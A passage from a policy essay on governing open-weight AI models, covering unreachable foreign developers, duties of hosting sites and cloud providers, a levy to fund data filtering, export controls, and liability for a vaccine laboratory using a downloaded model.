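In October 2025, OpenAI released free safety classifiers that firms can run with their own policies (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The deployer saves the cost of building a classifier but still pays to run it. In 2026, Reflection AI, another open developer, let its researchers publish discouraging results on unlearning, which could keep other developers from relying on methods whose effects don't last.

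### When nobody can reach the developer

Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A law that reached only American and European developers would therefore miss many of the strongest open models.

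The EU AI Act covers foreign developers, but authorities have much less power over one that publishes its weights and has no staff or property in the EU than over one that wants to do business there. Victims who win damages in court face the same problem collecting them.

Other developers cannot be made to pay, for various reasons. A small group may be unable to afford filtering, a non-profit may be exempt from EU product liability, and a bankrupt developer has no money to compensate victims and nobody to publish a repaired version. Grants and shared filters would help small groups and non-profits before training, but they would not remove hazardous knowledge from a model that is already public.

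Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The government could pay for a filtered model good enough that hospitals and laboratories would choose it over an unfiltered foreign one. Attackers could still choose the unfiltered one, so this would mainly reduce accidents and leaks among honest users. Funding a filtered model is still more promising than stopping American releases, which would probably push users towards Chinese models, according to Just Security.

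### Hosting sites and cloud companies

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. In an interview, co-author Stephen Casper defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He expects such an event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

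That prediction applies to a large share of models, so it is little help in ranking developers by blame. The study's discussion of distributors is more useful, because hosting sites and cloud companies are often easier to reach than the developer.

A site such as Hugging Face can remove models, restrict downloads and show test results, though it can't filter training data. It could also pay for tests of how quickly hazardous knowledge returns, if it tested only selected models. The longest fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues cost about $50 in computing, so the same run on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000. At that price, testing the 201 large models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025 would cost about $1 million, even if all of them were open. Testing all 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' study would cost $93 million even at $50 each. The tests also require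 hazardous text, so a government institute may be a better place to run them.

Cloud companies that run open models for customers are better placed to pay because they have contracts, accounts and income. Partnership on AI observes that such hosts may be able to monitor use much as application developers do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise argues that policymakers underrate cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools.

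A levy on selling access to open models could fund filtering without putting careful developers at a disadvantage. If these sales totaled $1 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $1 million, enough for two filters at the estimated $420,000 each. The cloud company in the earlier example could no longer avoid the cost by downloading someone else's filtered model. An attacker with a private machine would avoid both the levy and the monitoring, but honest customers would still help pay for a safer model.

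Some American officials have instead considered restricting models based on where they come from. The legal publication Lawfare describes a debate that includes making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Restricting models by origin is a bad way to reduce hazardous knowledge, because it would penalise a company for hosting a well-filtered Chinese model but not for hosting an unfiltered American one.

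### What export controls can and cannot do

Export controls work quickly on a closed model from a domestic company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam recounts that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

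The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while customers could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The restriction's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt.

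The government would have to act before developers publish an open model. The United States has so far not required export licenses for open weights because nobody can contain their distribution after publication, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A January 2025 rule, which the government does not currently enforce, explicitly exempted them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Every stronger open release, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted some closed American models from export controls.

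A licence for open models would mean checking who downloads them. According to another Just Security article, this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Licensing may also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

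Export controls restrict who may receive a model but don't remove anything from it. A government could make a licence conditional on filtering, but this would work only for developers that need a licence, and a Chinese company publishing its own model from China generally would not need one.

### The laboratory's downloaded model

Suppose the vaccine laboratory downloads its model from a foreign developer that doesn't answer its messages. The laboratory's plans for the model are not unusual. In *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI describes partners hosting its open models on their own premises for data security and fine-tuning them on specialised data.

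The laboratory should still prefer a model whose developer has published test results showing what the filter achieved, even if another model scores slightly higher on science. If no such model is good enough, the laboratory has to test the one it picks and secure the machine as if the model contained the hazardous knowledge. It should pay for this work, but not for hazardous knowledge already in the model it downloaded, unless it ignored a clear warning.

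The rules on damages may not protect the laboratory. If the developer is out of reach in the earlier example of a $100 million award, joint and several liability could make the laboratory pay all of it, although it had only 30% of the fault. Several liability would limit the laboratory's bill to $30 million, but the victims would lose the developer's $60 million. Fear of the larger bill could drive careful laboratories away from models with biological knowledge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that this knowledge could help them develop new therapies.

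A public fund could pay the developer's $60 million and try to recover it if the developer ever did business in the country. The 0.1% levy would take 60 years to raise that much, so the state would have to guarantee the fund or set a much higher levy. The state would also need an estimate of the risk. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

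The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by renting the open model from a cloud company. It would give up some privacy and control and still be responsible for its own fine-tuning. But the cloud company would have a contract with the laboratory and a record of who used the model. If an attacker stole a researcher's password, the company could close the account before the attacker had a copy of the weights.
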